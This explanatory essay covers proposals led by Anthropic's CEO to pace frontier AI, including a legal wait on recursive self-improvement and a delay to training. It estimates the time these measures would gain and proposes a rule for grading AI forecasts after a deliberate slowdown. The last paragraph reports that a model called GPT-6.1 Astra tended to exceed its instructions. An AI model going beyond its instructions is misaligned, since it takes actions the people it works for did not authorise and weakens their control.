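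Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. But Musk replied only "Dario is right", and Outlook India noted that neither Musk nor Altman had endorsed the full plan. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) lists Huang and Zuckerberg among the industry's opponents. Huang has a commercial reason to object, since companies that slow down may buy fewer chips.

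In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed a law to limit recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. It has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the training delay if its safety and security work was not good enough by January.

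### How much time the measures would gain

A 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research *g* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days costs

w × (1 − 1/g) days

With *g* at 1.2, for example, a 14-day wait causes a delay of a little over two days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that Anthropic is six Claude generations away from dangerous levels of capability. Six waits would then cause a total delay of about 14 days.

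In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) got a similar result from the AI Futures Project's much more detailed model. The table gives his median estimates.

| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

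He estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can keep working on better methods while they wait. The estimates for the waiting periods are very uncertain, and the one for 60 to 90 days rests on the generous assumption that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model.

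Even five months is less than half of the shortest delay Amodei had in mind in September. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, as saying that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Lifland thinks that safety researchers need many years and that America's lead is much too short for it to slow down alone for that long. He therefore wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the government negotiates with China.

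Congress could impose a much longer delay. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal rules were in place. Trump's opposition makes any strong law less likely, and it is unclear how hard Anthropic would push for one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that the only federal bill the company has supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says a strong federal law will be one of his top priorities.

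### Grading a forecast after a slowdown

Amodei predicts powerful AI by mid-2028 while asking for measures that would delay it. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but in July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). These positions are consistent, since people who expect dangerous AI soon have the most reason to ask for more time. But if the predicted date passes without the predicted system, the forecasters may have been wrong, or they may have persuaded others to slow down.

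Cancelling a conditional forecast whenever its condition fails would be too lenient, because a two-week pause could excuse a forecast that was wrong by ten years. It could also be unfair to good forecasters. Companies and governments are most likely to slow down when AI is advancing quickly, so cancelling would remove many forecasts that were about to come true.

A better rule is to extend the deadline by as much time as the slowdown cost:

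1. If the event happens by the original deadline, the forecast was right, even if companies slowed down.
2. If it doesn't, someone other than the forecaster estimates the shortest and longest delay that the slowdown could have caused.
3. The forecast was right if the event happens within the shortest extension, and wrong if it hasn't happened by the end of the longest. Anything in between is unsettled.
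4. If the slowdown stops the work indefinitely, the forecast counts as neither right nor wrong.

A forecast's deadline should be extended only if a condition that the forecaster stated in advance is not met. The AI Futures Project said a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", as quoted by thezvi. If a shortage of memory chips delays it until 2029, the forecast will have been wrong, because a shortage is not a deliberate slowdown.

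The original deadline for that forecast is 31 December 2027. Anthropic's 14-day wait, plus the two or three days added by its training delay, would move the deadline to about 17 January 2028. This extension is generous, because a system from any company would count, and Anthropic's delays matter only if Anthropic would have been first. If a 60- to 90-day wait became law in January 2027, the deadline would move to about the end of February 2028. If Congress halted advanced AI development in mid-2027, the forecast would be cancelled unless the system already existed.

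These extensions rely on estimates by Lifland, who is also one of the forecasters. An independent group should check his figures, although a forecaster who wanted an excuse would have given longer delays. The authors said "likely", so a single miss would be only modest evidence against them.

Anthropic's 2025 forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 was unconditional. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* would count the forecast as clearly false if AI obviously lacked the main abilities by the start of July 2027. Anthropic shouldn't get extra time if it delays its own training, because a company that predicts an unconditional date is also predicting that it won't choose to slow down.

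Graders will also need evidence that a slowdown was real. According to thezvi, OpenAI has suggested that companies publish the perplexity of their base models to help with pacing. A long period without improvement would be consistent with a pause in training, and independent evaluators inside the companies could confirm the reason. But thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received the full "employee-like" access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets. Outside confirmation of the reason matters because the same flaw can be both a safety problem and a commercial one. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its instructions, for example, was also a defect in a product meant to do people's work.
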